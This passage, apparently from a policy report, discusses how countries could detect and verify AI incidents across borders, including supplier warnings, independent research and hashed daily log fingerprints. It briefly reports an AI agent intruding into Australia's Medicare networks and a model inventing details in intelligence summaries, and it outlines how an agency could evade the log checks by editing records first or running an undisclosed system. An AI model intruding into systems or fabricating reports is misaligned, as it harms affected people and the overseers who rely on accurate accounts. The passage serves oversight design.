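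The most direct check is the affected country. If a foreign AI agent enters its networks, it has its own logs, which the other government can't delete. But someone has to look at them, and Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion only from OpenAI. The affected country may also keep quiet about what it has detected to avoid revealing how good its monitoring is. And it will have no logs of a failure that happened entirely inside the other country, such as a false report that nearly led the other country's navy to go after its ship.

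When several countries use the same model, its supplier can help by warning them all about faults. An American company could warn Australia and Britain along with its customers at home. Such warnings help much less between the United States and China, whose governments mostly rely on their own countries' companies. MacCarthy and Schonander note that by July 2026 the American government was restricting Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States. Secrecy laws may also stop a supplier from telling a foreign government about an incident on a military network, however serious the danger.

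Independent researchers can sometimes detect what neither a company nor a government has announced. For example, they found traces of OpenAI's agents in a Portuguese web archive. They can also download and test many Chinese models, whose weights are public. They may well discover that a model regularly invents details in intelligence summaries, but they won't discover that a particular general believed one of those summaries.

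Shared technical records could make it harder for governments to alter their AI logs after an incident. Each agency would keep its logs secret but run them through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, typically 64 characters. Changing one letter of the log produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the log from its fingerprint. The agency would send the day's fingerprint to the other country. If a dispute came up a year later, inspectors both sides trusted could recalculate the fingerprint from the log and compare it with the one sent, to see whether anyone had altered the log.

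The fingerprints wouldn't prove that the log was complete or true to begin with. An agency that noticed a failure at noon could edit the record before it sent the fingerprint at midnight, though hourly fingerprints would leave it less time. It could also run a second, undisclosed system or refuse to let inspectors see the log. A sudden gap in the fingerprints would at least look suspicious, as it did when Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data after Nyonoksa. Armed forces are unlikely to accept even this at first, because the inspectors would eventually have to read something secret. Government laboratories that test AI models would be an easier place to try it, since they already keep detailed logs and have less to hide.
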